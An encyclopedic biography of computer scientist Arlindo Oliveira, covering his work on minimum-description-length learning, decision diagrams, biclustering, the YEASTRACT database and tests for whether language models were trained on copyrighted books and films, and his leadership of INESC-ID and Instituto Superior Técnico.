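# Arlindo Oliveira: computer scientist, president of Instituto Superior Técnico and president of INESC

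## Education in Lisbon and Berkeley, and the research on learning small circuits

Arlindo Manuel Limede de Oliveira (born 4 June 1963) is a Portuguese computer scientist who has worked on machine learning, digital circuit design, string algorithms and bioinformatics. He is a professor at Instituto Superior Técnico (Técnico or IST), the engineering school of the University of Lisbon (until 2013, of the Technical University of Lisbon). He was president of IST from 2012 to 2019 and now heads INESC.

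INESC, the Instituto de Engenharia de Sistemas e Computadores, is the parent of a group of Portuguese research institutes. One of these is INESC-ID in Lisbon, a private non-profit that researches electronics, energy, telecommunications and information technology. It grew out of a branch of INESC in 2000, with INESC and Técnico as founding associates.

### From Lisbon to Berkeley

Oliveira was born in Angola, according to *Arlindo L. Oliveira*, his member profile at the Lisbon Academy of Sciences. He received his first degree (1986) and his master's (1989) in electrical and computer engineering from Técnico, and his doctorate (1994) from the University of California, Berkeley. Those dates come from *Curriculum Vitae*, which the Portuguese bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos publishes because he sits on its board. The Portuguese version mistakenly credits the doctorate to Técnico, but the English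 version and the dissertation's catalogue record both give Berkeley.

The early posts are harder to confirm because most of them rest on a single CV on the website of Macau University of Science and Technology, where he is a visiting professor. It lists him as a junior researcher at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 1986. Accounts differ on whether he began teaching at Técnico in 1984 or 1986; the CV lists him as a teaching assistant from 1986. In 1989 he won a Fulbright fellowship to study in the United States and moved to Berkeley, where he worked in the Electronics Research Laboratory until 1994. In 1995 he was back in Lisbon as an assistant professor at Técnico and a senior researcher at INESC. There, he and other recent PhDs formed a group on the automatic design of electronic circuits, according to a brochure honouring him (Instituto Superior Técnico, 2020).

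Oliveira's link with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a visiting professorship, dated 2022 in the Macau CV. He has no degree from there.

### Learning as a search for the simplest rule

Oliveira's supervisor at Berkeley was Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, a specialist in chip-design software. Oliveira's dissertation, *Inductive Learning by Selection of Minimal Complexity Representations* (1994), applies a chip designer's habits to machine learning. It addresses the old problem of using labelled examples, each with a list of attributes, to find a rule that will also label new examples correctly. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, including one that just memorises them and is no use on anything new. Oliveira used a form of Occam's razor precise enough to compute, which turns learning into the optimisation problem of finding the least complex rule among those that fit the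 data well.

The precise form is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978. Choose the hypothesis h that minimises

L(h) + L(D | h)

where L(h) is the number of bits it takes to write down the hypothesis, and L(D | h) the number it takes to write down the data D for a reader who already has h. The idea underneath, as Grunwald (2000), in *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length*, put it, is that any regularity in data can serve to compress them.

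Suppose 1,000 examples each have a yes-or-no label. Sending the labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. If a short rule predicts all but ten of them, the sender can transmit the rule and a list of the ten exceptions instead, which may take only a couple of hundred bits. A more elaborate rule could cover the exceptions too, but the extra detail might take more bits than the list. The principle then favours the short rule, despite its ten mistakes on the training data. This helps prevent overfitting, where a rule fits chance patterns in its examples and then does badly on new ones.

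The length of a rule depends on the language for writing rules, so "simplest" always means simplest in some chosen representation. Oliveira's dissertation covers four:

- two-level networks of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough
- multilevel Boolean networks
- decision graphs
- finite state machines, which read a sequence symbol by symbol and change state as they go

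He gave learning algorithms for the first three. All of them are heuristic, meaning they look for a small solution but may not find the smallest. Experience in chip design helps here, because engineers in logic synthesis had spent years on programs that find a small circuit for a given function. Learning from examples is the same task, except that the examples specify the output for only some inputs and the program can choose the rest.

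### Muesli and its worked example

A Boolean network is a circuit of simple nodes, each computing a yes-or-no function of its inputs. It translates directly into logic gates, whereas each node in an ordinary neural network performs many floating-point operations, which require a lot of digital hardware. In *Learning Complex Boolean Functions*, a paper for the 1993 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), Oliveira and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli presented two algorithms, Muesli and Fulfringe, that build Boolean networks from examples. Finding the smallest network that fits a training set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Both algorithms are greedy, meaning that they take whatever looks best at each step.

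What "looks best" means for Muesli comes from information theory. The entropy of a variable X measures the uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. If someone learns the value of another variable Y, the uncertainty that remains on average is

H(X | Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x | y) log₂ p(x | y)

and the mutual information between Y and X is the difference:

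I(Y, X) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

In Muesli, X is the correct label and Y is the output of one or more nodes in the network. If the information that the network's output gives about the label equals the label's entropy, the output fully determines the label, and the network has learned the training set.

Muesli keeps a list of nodes that initially holds only the inputs. It sorts the list so that the most informative node comes first, then the node that adds most to the first, and so on. Starting with the first node as the active one, it looks for a function of that node and one other that raises the information. If it finds one, it adds the function to the list as a new node. If not, it makes the second node active, then the third, up to a limit. If none of these nodes yields such a function, it tries functions of three inputs, then four. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs but 256 of three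 and 65,536 of four, so for the larger ones it replaces exhaustive search with a standard heuristic for splitting graphs in two.

Oliveira and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli illustrated this on the function f = ab + cde, which is 1 when a and b are both 1, or when c, d and e are all 1. Of the 32 possible inputs, 11 make f equal to 1, so the target, the entropy of f, is 0.928 bits.

The best single inputs are a and b, which each carry 0.162 bits of information about f, while c, d and e each carry under 0.03 bits. Muesli combines a and b into a new node x = ab. When x is 1, which happens a quarter of the time, f is 1. When x is 0, f is 1 only if cde is 1, which happens one time in eight, so the entropy of f is 0.544 bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore ¾ × 0.544 = 0.408 bits, and x carries 0.928 − 0.408 = 0.521 bits.

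No function of x and one other node carries more information about f than x does, because the missing part of f needs three inputs at once. Muesli therefore keeps x and builds a helper node, starting from c, the second node in the list. Together, x and c carry 0.624 bits (the paper gives 0.63, but the value rounds to 0.62). Combining c with d gives y = cd, which raises the total with x to 0.741 bits. Combining y with e gives w = cde, which raises it to 0.928 bits, the whole entropy of f. Muesli then returns to the first node and finds z = x + w, which carries all 0.928 bits by itself, so four two-input gates reproduce f exactly.

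### How well the networks generalised

The example used all 32 possible inputs, so it shows how the search runs but not whether the result holds for unseen cases. To test that, Oliveira and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli used 11 functions with 12 to 80 input variables. For each function they drew five random training sets, of 1,200 to 4,160 examples depending on the function, and measured accuracy on 4,000 other examples. They also ran two established methods for comparison: an ID3-type decision-tree learner, and cascade-correlation, a neural network that adds units one at a time as it trains.

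Muesli averaged 95.97% and Fulfringe 99.71%, against about 85% for ID3 and 87% for cascade-correlation. The averages hide a good deal, as five of the functions show (accuracy in per cent):

| Function | Inputs | Muesli | Fulfringe | ID3 | Cascade-correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dnf1 | 80 | 99.91 | 99.98 | 82.09 | 75.38 |
| dnf4 | 64 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 72.61 | 58.41 |
| xor4_16 | 16 | 98.35 | 100.00 | 75.20 | 99.91 |
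| xor5_32 | 32 | 60.16 | 100.00 | 51.41 | 99.97 |
| carry8 | 16 | 99.50 | 98.71 | 96.70 | 99.22 |

Muesli's one bad result is on xor5_32, a function built from exclusive-ors. (The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.) In four of the five runs it found no solution in the time allowed, and the average implies that those four networks were about as accurate as random guessing. Without this function Muesli's overall average would be 99.55%. It fails here because its greedy search chooses each step by information gain. If f is the exclusive-or of several independent inputs, knowing some but not all of them gives no information about f, so every partial step scores zero and the search has no basis for choosing one.

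Fulfringe avoids this problem differently. It first grows an ordinary decision tree, then looks near the ends of the branches for small patterns of tests that amount to a Boolean function of two attributes. It adds each such function as a new attribute, grows a fresh tree, and repeats the process until a single test is enough for the whole classification. Earlier methods of this family recognised patterns for eight of the ten two-variable functions that depend on both variables. Oliveira and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli added the other two, the exclusive-or and its complement, and Fulfringe scored 100% on both exclusive-or functions. Its running time becomes prohibitive on larger problems, where Muesli is much faster.

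The two authors called their algorithms, Muesli and Fulfringe, consistently superior to ID3 and cascade-correlation. Both beat ID3 on all 11 functions, but cascade-correlation beat Muesli on both exclusive-or functions and narrowly beat Fulfringe on carry8. The choice of functions also helped, because all 11 have a compact Boolean description, which is what the two algorithms look for.

So the paper's two applications are a fairer test, since nobody knew whether a small Boolean network could do either job. One was cleaning up noisy images. The researchers flipped each bit of a 16-level grey image with 5% probability, then trained a Fulfringe network to recover a pixel from the 100 bits in the 5-by-5 patch around it. They printed a picture of the result but no error rate, so it is hard to judge how well the network did.

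The other was handwriting. They trained Muesli on 53,629 handwritten digits from the US standards institute NIST, each reduced to a 16-by-16 grid of black and white squares, and stopped it after 48 hours on a DECstation workstation. The resulting network correctly classified 93.9% of 52,467 other digits. As a chip in the technology of the day, it would have occupied 78.8 square millimetres. Oliveira and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli thought the accuracy compared well with other methods that used little knowledge of the domain, but acknowledged that it fell short of the best published results. Convolutional neural networks have since achieved well above 99% accuracy on standard sets of handwritten digits.

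### Decision graphs

Muesli and Fulfringe look for a network that fits the training data up to a set level, but they have no explicit way to decide when to accept an error in exchange for a simpler rule. *Using the Minimum Description Length Principle to Infer Reduced Ordered Decision Graphs* (1996), a journal article by Oliveira and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, uses description length to make that decision. It develops a shorter conference paper, *Inferring Reduced Ordered Decision Graphs of Minimum Description Length* (1995). Oliveira was at Técnico by the time the journal article appeared.

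A decision tree classifies an example by testing one variable at a time and following the matching branch until it reaches an answer. Its weakness is that it may have to repeat the same tests in different branches. A tree for f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ needs six tests because it has to check x₃ and x₄ in two places, once when x₁ is 0 and again when x₁ is 1 but x₂ is 0. In a decision graph, branches may rejoin, so both cases can share one copy of these tests, and the graph needs only four tests in total.

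Such a graph is ordered if every path tests the variables in the same sequence, though a path may skip some. It is reduced if no two nodes branch in exactly the same way and no node's two branches lead to the same place. For a fixed order of the variables, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced ordered decision graph. Chip designers already used these graphs heavily for that reason, and the two authors could borrow the designers' software.

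The description length of a graph has two parts. The first is the graph itself. A node that appears for the first time costs one marker bit, then the name of the variable it tests, then the descriptions of the two nodes it leads to. A node that has already appeared costs one marker bit and a reference, which takes log₂ r bits if r nodes have come before. Sharing is therefore cheap. The second part is the list of training examples that the graph gets wrong. With k exceptions among m examples, its length is

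log₂ m + log₂ C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m. The first term states how many exceptions there are and the second states which ones.

For 1,000 examples and ten exceptions, this comes to about 88 bits, compared with 10 bits for no exceptions. In a graph with 16 variables and some 30 nodes, each node takes roughly 11 bits. So getting ten training examples wrong is worthwhile if it lets the graph lose eight nodes, but not if it can lose only five.

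The program, called smog, builds three starting graphs by different methods, one of them based on Fulfringe, and keeps the one with the shortest description. Then it shrinks the graph by local changes:

1. It reorders the variables, moving each one up and down the sequence and leaving it where the graph is smallest.
2. It tries to delete a node. Each branch that led to the node has to go somewhere else, and smog picks the existing node that makes the fewest errors on the training examples coming down that branch. If the total description gets shorter, the change stands; otherwise smog undoes it and tries another node.
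3. If no single deletion helps, it tries to replace two nodes with one new node, chosen to make the fewest errors on the examples that reach either of them. This is slower, because there are many more pairs than nodes.

The loop ends when neither kind of change shortens the description. That point is only a local minimum, and in many cases the graphs remained larger than the best ones known.

Oliveira and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli compared smog with C4.5, a popular decision-tree program, using ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats until each tenth has been tested. Smog had the lower average error on each of 13 artificial problems with regular structure. The widest gap was on par5_32, a parity function (a chain of exclusive-ors) over 32 inputs, where smog made no errors and C4.5 was wrong half the time. In another problem,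 with 11 inputs, three control inputs select which of eight data inputs determines the answer. A good tree tests the control inputs first, but a greedy learner starts with the data inputs because they look more informative. Smog has a step that corrects this order, and its error was zero, compared with 5.8% for C4.5.

An outside group at the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory also tested smog on the group's own benchmark of mostly complex functions of eight Boolean attributes, where smog did better overall than C4.5 and two other methods. This is stronger evidence than the results on the 13 artificial problems, five of which Oliveira had picked because they were known to have small decision graphs.

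Smog's advantage mostly disappeared on data from the University of California, Irvine repository, a public collection that includes many real-world problems. It did well on board games such as noughts and crosses, with 2.8% error against 7.1% for C4.5, but C4.5 was clearly better on two credit-scoring sets, with 14.0% error against 19.6% on one and 28.7% against 34.4% on the other. Decision graphs brought little or no gain on problems with continuous attributes, and smog was considerably slower throughout. The authors cited a 1994 result by Schaffer that any learning method's gains on some problems must come with losses on others, and they argued only that a preference for small graphs suits many problems of interest.

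## Research on circuits, genes and language models

Smog's search often stopped at graphs larger than the best ones known. Oliveira next worked on a method guaranteed to find the smallest graph. His circuit-design group in Lisbon was called ALGOS (algorithms for optimisation and simulation), according to Instituto Superior Técnico. His CV at Macau University of Science and Technology lists him as a research associate from 1996 to 2009 at the Berkeley laboratories of Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. According to the CV, Cadence paid 1.1 million dollars for a project on machine learning in circuit design that ran from 1995 to 2007.

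### The smallest decision diagram

Chip designers call a reduced ordered decision graph a binary decision diagram, or BDD. They often need one for a function that is only partly specified, because some inputs never occur or their outputs do not matter. The outputs the designer chooses for those inputs affect the size of the diagram.

*An implicit formulation for exact BDD minimization* (1996), by Oliveira, Luca Carloni, Tiziano Villa and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, gives an example with three inputs. The output must be 1 for 011 and 111, and 0 for 010, 110 and 101, but can be either for 000, 001 and 100. The binary decision diagram needs five tests if those three free outputs are all set to 1, but only two if they are all set to 0, because the function is then "x₂ and x₃".

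Three free outputs allow only eight combinations, but the number doubles with each further one. The four authors proved that the problem is NP-complete, then learned that Sauerhoff and Wegener had already proved it in a technical report. Their own method avoids going through the combinations:

1. Draw a diagram with three end points: 0, 1 and "free".
2. Find the nodes that could merge. Two nodes are compatible if no input leads to 0 from one and to 1 from the other. (Nodes that test different variables must also meet a condition that protects the order of the variables.)
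3. Record what each merger entails. If two nodes that test the same variable merge, the nodes on their 0-branches must merge too, and so must those on their 1-branches.
4. Choose the fewest groups of nodes such that every node is in some group and the chosen groups also provide for every merger that step 3 requires. Each group becomes one node of the final diagram.

Step 4 is a covering problem in which choosing one group may make another compulsory. Nearly the same problem arises when simplifying finite state machines, so the team adapted a program that Villa and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli had helped develop for that purpose. There can be more than 10¹⁷ candidate groups, which the program stores compactly as a separate BDD instead of listing them individually.

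The exact method solved 11 of 12 problems from machine learning within the six-hour limit. On the hardest, it took two and a half hours and found a diagram of 17 nodes, compared with 45 from a standard heuristic called restrict. It also solved 28 of 32 problems from a circuit benchmark, but restrict had already found the minimum in 12 of those 28. The exact method was therefore more useful in learning, where a needlessly large diagram tends to predict badly. Designers could also use it to measure how close their faster heuristics came to the minimum.

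Oliveira is the first of the four authors, and a journal version followed in 1998. His contribution is clearest in his research on watermarks that identify the owner of a chip design, because the computer-science bibliography dblp lists him as sole author of both papers (1999 and 2001).

### Genes that agree only under some conditions

In 2002 Oliveira co-founded a second group at INESC-ID, Knowledge Discovery and Bioinformatics (KDBIO), to apply algorithms to biology. The start-up HeartGenetics later grew out of the group, according to Instituto Superior Técnico. One of the group's main subjects was gene expression, meaning how active each gene is. A laboratory can measure the expression of thousands of genes at once under different conditions, such as heat, a drug or a disease. The measurements form a table with a row for each gene and a column for each condition.

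Biologists want to know which genes work together. Ordinary clustering looks for rows that are similar across all the columns, and this table shows how that can fail:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Gene B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Gene C | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Under the first three conditions, gene B is always 1 above gene A and gene C always 3 above it, so the correlation between A and B is 1. Including the fourth condition lowers it to −0.16, and a program that compares whole rows would detect no link between them.

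Madeira and Oliveira explained in *Biclustering Algorithms for Biological Data Analysis* (2004) that cells may regulate a set of genes together under some conditions, while the same genes act almost independently under others. A gene can also take part in several processes, but many clustering methods put it in exactly one cluster.

Biclustering selects rows and columns at the same time. A bicluster is a subset I of the rows and a subset J of the columns such that the chosen rows behave alike across the chosen columns. A gene may belong to several biclusters or to none. Yizong Cheng and George Church had introduced the term to gene-expression analysis, and other methods soon followed, each with its own idea of "alike". The survey by Sara Madeira and Oliveira put them in order. It sorts biclusters into four main types:

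| Type | What the rows have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant values | Every entry is the same | (3, 3, 3), (3, 3, 3) |
| Constant rows or columns | Each row, or each column, keeps one value | (2, 2, 2), (5, 5, 5) |
| Coherent values | Rows differ by an added or multiplied constant | (1, 2, 5), (2, 3, 6) |
| Coherent evolutions | Rows rise and fall together, by any amount | (1, 4, 2), (10, 90, 30) |

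Coherent values with an added constant are especially useful because expression tables usually hold logarithms. A constant difference between two rows of logarithms means that one gene's activity is always the same multiple of the other's.

Noise makes perfect patterns rare, so a program needs a measure of how far a bicluster is from perfect. Cheng and Church used the mean squared residue. Write aᵢⱼ for the entry in row i and column j, aᵢJ for the mean of row i within the bicluster, aIⱼ for the mean of column j, and aIJ for the mean of all the entries. The residue of an entry is

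rᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − aᵢJ − aIⱼ + aIJ

and the score H of the bicluster is the average of the squared residues:

H(I, J) = (1 / |I||J|) Σ rᵢⱼ²

The residue is the part of an entry that the general levels of its row and column do not explain. If the bicluster includes only the first three conditions, the row mean for gene A is 8/3, the column mean for condition 1 is 7/3 and the overall mean is 4. The residue for gene A under condition 1 is therefore 1 − 8/3 − 7/3 + 4 = 0. The other eight residues are also 0, so H = 0.

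Adding condition 4 breaks the pattern. Gene A's new entry has a residue of 3.75, and its three old entries now have residues of −1.25 each because the row's mean has changed. H is 2.375 over all twelve entries.

Finding the best bicluster is NP-complete even if every entry is 0 or 1 and the aim is just the largest block of 1s, so most methods are heuristic. Hibbs outlined Cheng and Church's method in *Biclustering Algorithms for Biological Data Analysis*, a set of lecture slides on the survey. Cheng and Church's program repeatedly removes the row or column whose removal lowers H most, until H falls below a chosen threshold. It then adds back any that do not raise H, replaces the bicluster's entries with random numbers and starts again. In the example, it would first drop condition 4, which brings H to zero. Any single row has a residue of zero, so the search must also favour larger biclusters.

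The survey also classifies methods by whether their biclusters may overlap, how they search and what people use them for, including applications outside biology such as marketing and election analysis. Its contribution is this classification rather than a new algorithm. Madeira is the first of its two authors.

### A linear-time method for time series

Madeira and Oliveira then found that the problem can be solved exactly and quickly when the columns are successive moments in time, because a biological process usually shows up as an unbroken run of columns. Twenty time points have over a million subsets but only 210 unbroken runs. They presented a linear-time algorithm for such data at a 2005 workshop and published a journal version in 2010 with the biologists Miguel Teixeira and Isabel Sá-Correia.

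The method first replaces numbers with letters: U if a gene's activity goes up from one time point to the next, D if it goes down and N if it barely changes. Each letter also gets the number of its time step, so that two genes match only if they do the same thing at the same time. Three genes might then read:

- Gene A: U1 D2 U3 N4
- Gene B: D1 D2 U3 N4
- Gene C: U1 D2 U3 D4

Finding biclusters now means finding stretches of text that several rows share, which can be done efficiently with a suffix tree. The tree stores every ending of every string as a path from the root, and endings that begin alike share the first part of their path. All three genes have an ending that begins with D2 U3, so these endings share a path that forks after U3. This fork marks a bicluster of three genes and two time steps. Another fork, after U1 D2 U3, marks a longer pattern that only genes A and C share.

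Some forks are redundant. For example, all three genes share U3, but only as the end of D2 U3, which already covers the same genes. The algorithm discards these forks using the tree's links from each string to the same string without its first letter. The remaining forks give every bicluster that cannot be extended by another gene or time step. Building the tree and checking the forks takes time proportional to the size of the table.

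The weak point is the conversion to letters, because noise that turns one U into an N prevents an otherwise perfect match. In 2009 Madeira and Oliveira published a version that allows approximate patterns but is slower, running in polynomial rather than linear time.

Oliveira also worked on string algorithms. He was already familiar with suffix trees, and with Luís Russo and Gonzalo Navarro he developed compressed versions that use much less memory.

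In a 2020 brochure written to honour Oliveira, Instituto Superior Técnico credited him with more than 150 scientific papers and over 7,000 citations across his career. In May 2025 the dblp database listed 37 of his journal articles and 80 of his conference papers, but it mainly covers computer science and leaves out some of his work in biology and medicine.

### YEASTRACT

Biologists at Técnico and computer scientists at INESC-ID also worked together to build YEASTRACT, a database first released in 2006. It records which transcription factors control which genes in baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA near a gene and turn its activity up or down.

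Teixeira, Monteiro and colleagues (2013) reported in *The YEASTRACT database* that the database held 206,299 links between transcription factors and target genes. Curators had manually reviewed 1,337 articles to record the evidence for each link and the experimental conditions. Some experiments show that the transcription factor, a protein, binds to DNA near the gene. Others show that the gene's activity changes when researchers remove or alter the protein, which may be an indirect effect. The two kinds of evidence often don't match. For example, the factor Pdr1 binds near 393 genes and affects the activity of 1,122, but only 116 genes are in both groups.

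A biologist who finds that a drug activates a hundred genes can use YEASTRACT to identify factors that might be responsible. Ranking factors by how many of the listed genes they target works poorly, because the number of known targets ranges from one to 4,776, and a factor with thousands will rank near the top for almost any list. The 2013 release therefore added two other rankings. One compares a factor's share of the user's list with its share of the whole genome. The other, TFRank, follows chains of control through the network, so it can also count a factor's effects through other factors.

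Teixeira and colleagues tried TFRank on genes that respond to quinine, which starves yeast of glucose. TFRank identified six transcription factors that help yeast live on other sources of carbon, while simple counting gave regulators with more general roles. The example illustrates the method well but is a weak test of it, because the team chose one simple case whose answer it already knew.

The team counted about 8,500 users and nearly 170,000 queries a year for YEASTRACT. Better evidence of its usefulness is that Stanford's main reference database for yeast imports YEASTRACT's links to supplement its own, as Costanzo, Engel and colleagues (2013) described in *Saccharomyces genome database provides new regulation data*.

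Oliveira worked on the computing side of the project. KDBIO wrote the tools, while the biologists kept the data up to date. He is ninth of ten authors on the 2006 paper, twelfth of fourteen on the 2013 paper and sixth of seven on the paper that introduced TFRank. The project has since continued without him. *YEASTRACT+* (Teixeira, Viana and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include Jorge Oliveira but not Arlindo, described a portal with 304,547 links for eleven yeast species.

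### Did the model read the book?

According to his CV, Oliveira has led a new group on machine learning and knowledge discovery at INESC-ID since 2020. Much of his recent work is medical, including neural networks that trace the coronary arteries in X-ray images or detect strokes in CT scans. He has also worked on how to tell whether a company trained its language model on a particular book when it keeps the training data secret, a question that comes up in copyright disputes.

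Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, proposed a multiple-choice test for whether a language model was trained on a particular book. Another language model, Claude 2, paraphrases a passage from the book three times, and the model under test has to pick the original out of the four versions. Models tend to favour certain positions, such as answer A, so the test presents the versions in all 24 possible orders, which makes 720 questions for thirty passages. Guessing would give 25% right answers, but the test compares the model's score with its score on books that came out after its training ended. If the model does much better on the suspect book, it was probably trained on the text.

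The team assembled passages from 165 books, some published in 2023 or later and the others mostly older bestsellers. ChatGPT chose the true passage from the older books 72% of the time, and Claude 2.1 73%. For five other models, the team measured how well the scores separate old books from new using AUC, the chance that a random old book scores higher than a random new one. DE-COP averaged 0.921, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

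Two of the paper's main comparisons make the method look better than it is. The reported gain of 9.6% is over Min-K%-Prob, which averaged 0.840. A simpler check, which compares how predictable a text is with and without its capital letters, averaged 0.900, so the gain over that is only about 2%. The abstract also compares DE-COP's 72% on closed models with about 4% for earlier methods. That 4% comes from asking a model to continue a passage in nearly the original words, which it is very unlikely to do by chance.

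A more serious doubt is that paraphrases of old books may simply have been easier to spot. The team gave the same task to ten people, who got 34% right overall and did better on the new books than on the old. This counts against that explanation, although Duarte and colleagues noted that some of the ten were not native speakers and may have struggled with older English. They also acknowledged that bestsellers are widely quoted online. A model could recognise a famous passage without having been trained on the book.

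*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applied the test to 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, O'Reilly's company. On text behind the paywall, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.82, while the smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o ran from 0.60 to 0.96. Rosenblat and colleagues treated the result as evidence, but not proof, of training on the books.

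DE-COP needs a whole book to work with. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it scores only 58 to 63 out of 100 on single passages, which Duarte's team did not design it to test. DE-COP is also slow, taking about ten minutes per book on the open model LLaMA-2 70B, according to *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025).

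There is a wider dispute about all tests of this kind. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reviews earlier work in which "blind" methods, which never use the model, did as well as published tests using only differences between the older and newer texts. DE-COP is less exposed to this problem because it compares each passage with paraphrases of the same content, but it still relies on comparing old books with new ones.

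### From books to films

The team itself criticised multiple-choice tests a year later. In *DIS-CO*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show models that handle both images and text a frame from a film and ask for the title, without giving options. Their collection has 14,000 frames from 100 films. Some frames show main characters, while "neutral" ones show only things like landscapes, objects or minor characters.

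GPT-4o correctly named the film for 34% of the neutral frames from older films, but for only 0.2% of those from films released after its training. When given four titles to choose from, it scored 72% on the older films and 41% on the new ones, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The multiple-choice format therefore made it look as though the new films had been in the training data.

A model might also work out a film's title from what the frame depicts. The researchers therefore gave the model a written description of each frame and discarded the frames whose film it could identify from the description alone. GPT-4o's score on the older films fell to 23%. Ten human volunteers recognised 19% of neutral frames from films they had seen and 2% from films they had not.

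Duarte and colleagues concluded that the models' training data probably included some copyrighted film material, though not necessarily whole films. Trailers and stills circulate online, and a written description cannot show whether the training data included those. The test is also easy to defeat. After further training on about 500 frames of *Moana*, a small model answered "Copyrighted Content" instead of giving the title, and it began to do the same for other animated films.

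A third method, *RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025), tries to get the model to reproduce the text itself. A second model compares each attempt with the real passage and gives feedback for another try. On copyrighted books, this raised GPT-4.1's average overlap score from 0.38 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match.

André Duarte, who worked at INESC-ID and Técnico and later also at Carnegie Mellon University, is the first author of all three papers. Oliveira is third of four authors on DE-COP and DIS-CO and fourth of six on RECAP. The author order does not show exactly what he contributed, but he and Duarte had already published a paper on matching postal addresses in 2023 as its only two authors.

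## Leading INESC-ID, Técnico and INESC, and advising governments

Oliveira and Duarte did part of their work together at INESC-ID, an institute that Oliveira had helped set up and later ran. Oliveira went on to head both its owners, first Técnico and then INESC.

### INESC-ID and the associate laboratory

Técnico holds 51% of INESC-ID and INESC holds 49%, according to INESC-ID's *Relatório de Atividades 2019* (2021), which also describes the institute's governance. All the institute's researchers with doctorates sit on a Scientific Council, which draws up the strategic plan and proposes a board of directors. A General Council then appoints the board for two years and approves the yearly plan and budget. Técnico has three of the General Council's six seats, INESC has two, and the president of the Scientific Council has the last. The board, headed by the institute's president, handles general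 management. A president who wants to change the institute's direction therefore needs the support of both the researchers and the owners. If similar rules applied in 2004, Oliveira needed the same support to become president.

Oliveira sat on INESC-ID's board from its creation in 2000 and was its president from 2004 to 2009. The 2020 brochure from Instituto Superior Técnico describes him as one of the leaders of INESC-ID's founding and perhaps the most decisive person in shaping its culture. Técnico is INESC-ID's majority owner and Oliveira is a former president of Técnico, so the brochure is not an independent source, and its claim about culture is hard to check.

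One event of his presidency is easy to check. On 3 December 2004 the science minister made INESC-ID an associate laboratory. (Some accounts give 2005, but the institute's report cites the ministerial order by date.) Portugal had introduced this status five years earlier in Decree-Law 125/99, which appeared in the official gazette, Diário da República (1999). It ties a research institute to the government's science policy, as follows:

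1. The institute applies. If it is private, it must be non-profit and already have public-utility status.
2. The minister decides, on the basis of evaluations, whether the institute can pursue specific policy goals in a stable and competent way. The status lasts for up to ten years.
3. The state and the laboratory sign a contract that fixes the activities, the goals, the deadlines and the public money.
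4. The government must formally consult the laboratory on national science programmes, and the laboratory joins the bodies that coordinate them.
5. Halfway through the term, evaluators review the laboratory's whole performance. A bad result can end the status or change the contract, and a good result at the end of the term allows renewal.

INESC-ID obtained public-utility status in September 2003, when Oliveira was a board member but not yet president. It gained associate status in his first year as president, but the case for that status must have rested largely on its researchers' earlier work.

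The status was not especially rare either. The national science-funding agency, FCT (2022), reported that it had approved all six applications it evaluated in early 2005, bringing the number of associate laboratories to 21. INESC-ID announced that 40 institutions or consortia qualified when it later renewed its status.

Associate laboratory status did bring money. FCT's *Laboratórios Associados (26)* (2013) gives the agency's core funding for 2007 to 2011, which overlaps with the second half of Oliveira's presidency. The 26 associate laboratories received €209.4 million, or about €8 million each. The 164 ordinary research units in engineering and the exact, natural and health sciences received €82 million, or about €0.5 million each. Part of this gap arises because associate laboratories tend to be large, and some combine several institutes. The figures exclude fellowships and individual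 project grants.

INESC-ID spent some of its share on fixed-term contracts of up to five years for researchers with doctorates, which it advertised in *fyi -- research, Portugal* (2005). The associate laboratory contract paid for these posts, and applicants had to write to Oliveira. The fields ranged from mobile networks and chip design to speech translation, and they included his own subject at the time, algorithms for biological data. The funding agency's newer rules, from FCT (2022), oblige each associate laboratory to commit to a number of permanent contracts for staff with doctorates, because the agency sees the ability to offer such careers as a distinguishing feature of these laboratories.

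INESC-ID now has more than 750 researchers, students and staff, and the agency rated it "Excellent" in 2025, according to INESC-ID's *Who We Are*. Others had been president for some 16 years by then, so these figures are weak evidence about Oliveira's own time there.

During the same years, he was also president of the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence (2004 and 2005) and chair of Técnico's computer science department (2007 and 2008). Técnico's brochure lists him as a founder of that department, the school's first new department in several decades. According to his CV at Macau University of Science and Technology, he coordinated the evaluation of computer science fellowships and research projects from 2006 to 2008 for FCT, the agency that funded INESC-ID.

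### Técnico

Oliveira left INESC-ID in 2009 to become Técnico's vice-president for administration and finance under António Cruz Serra. Técnico's *Relatório de Atividades do IST Anexos* (2012), the annex to the school's report on 2011, lists two other vice-presidents, one for the Taguspark campus outside Lisbon and one for international affairs. In 2011 the school gained a third campus when it took over the former nuclear technology institute in Loures, according to Wikipedia's *Instituto Superior Técnico*. Oliveira was still vice-president at the time and became president the following year.

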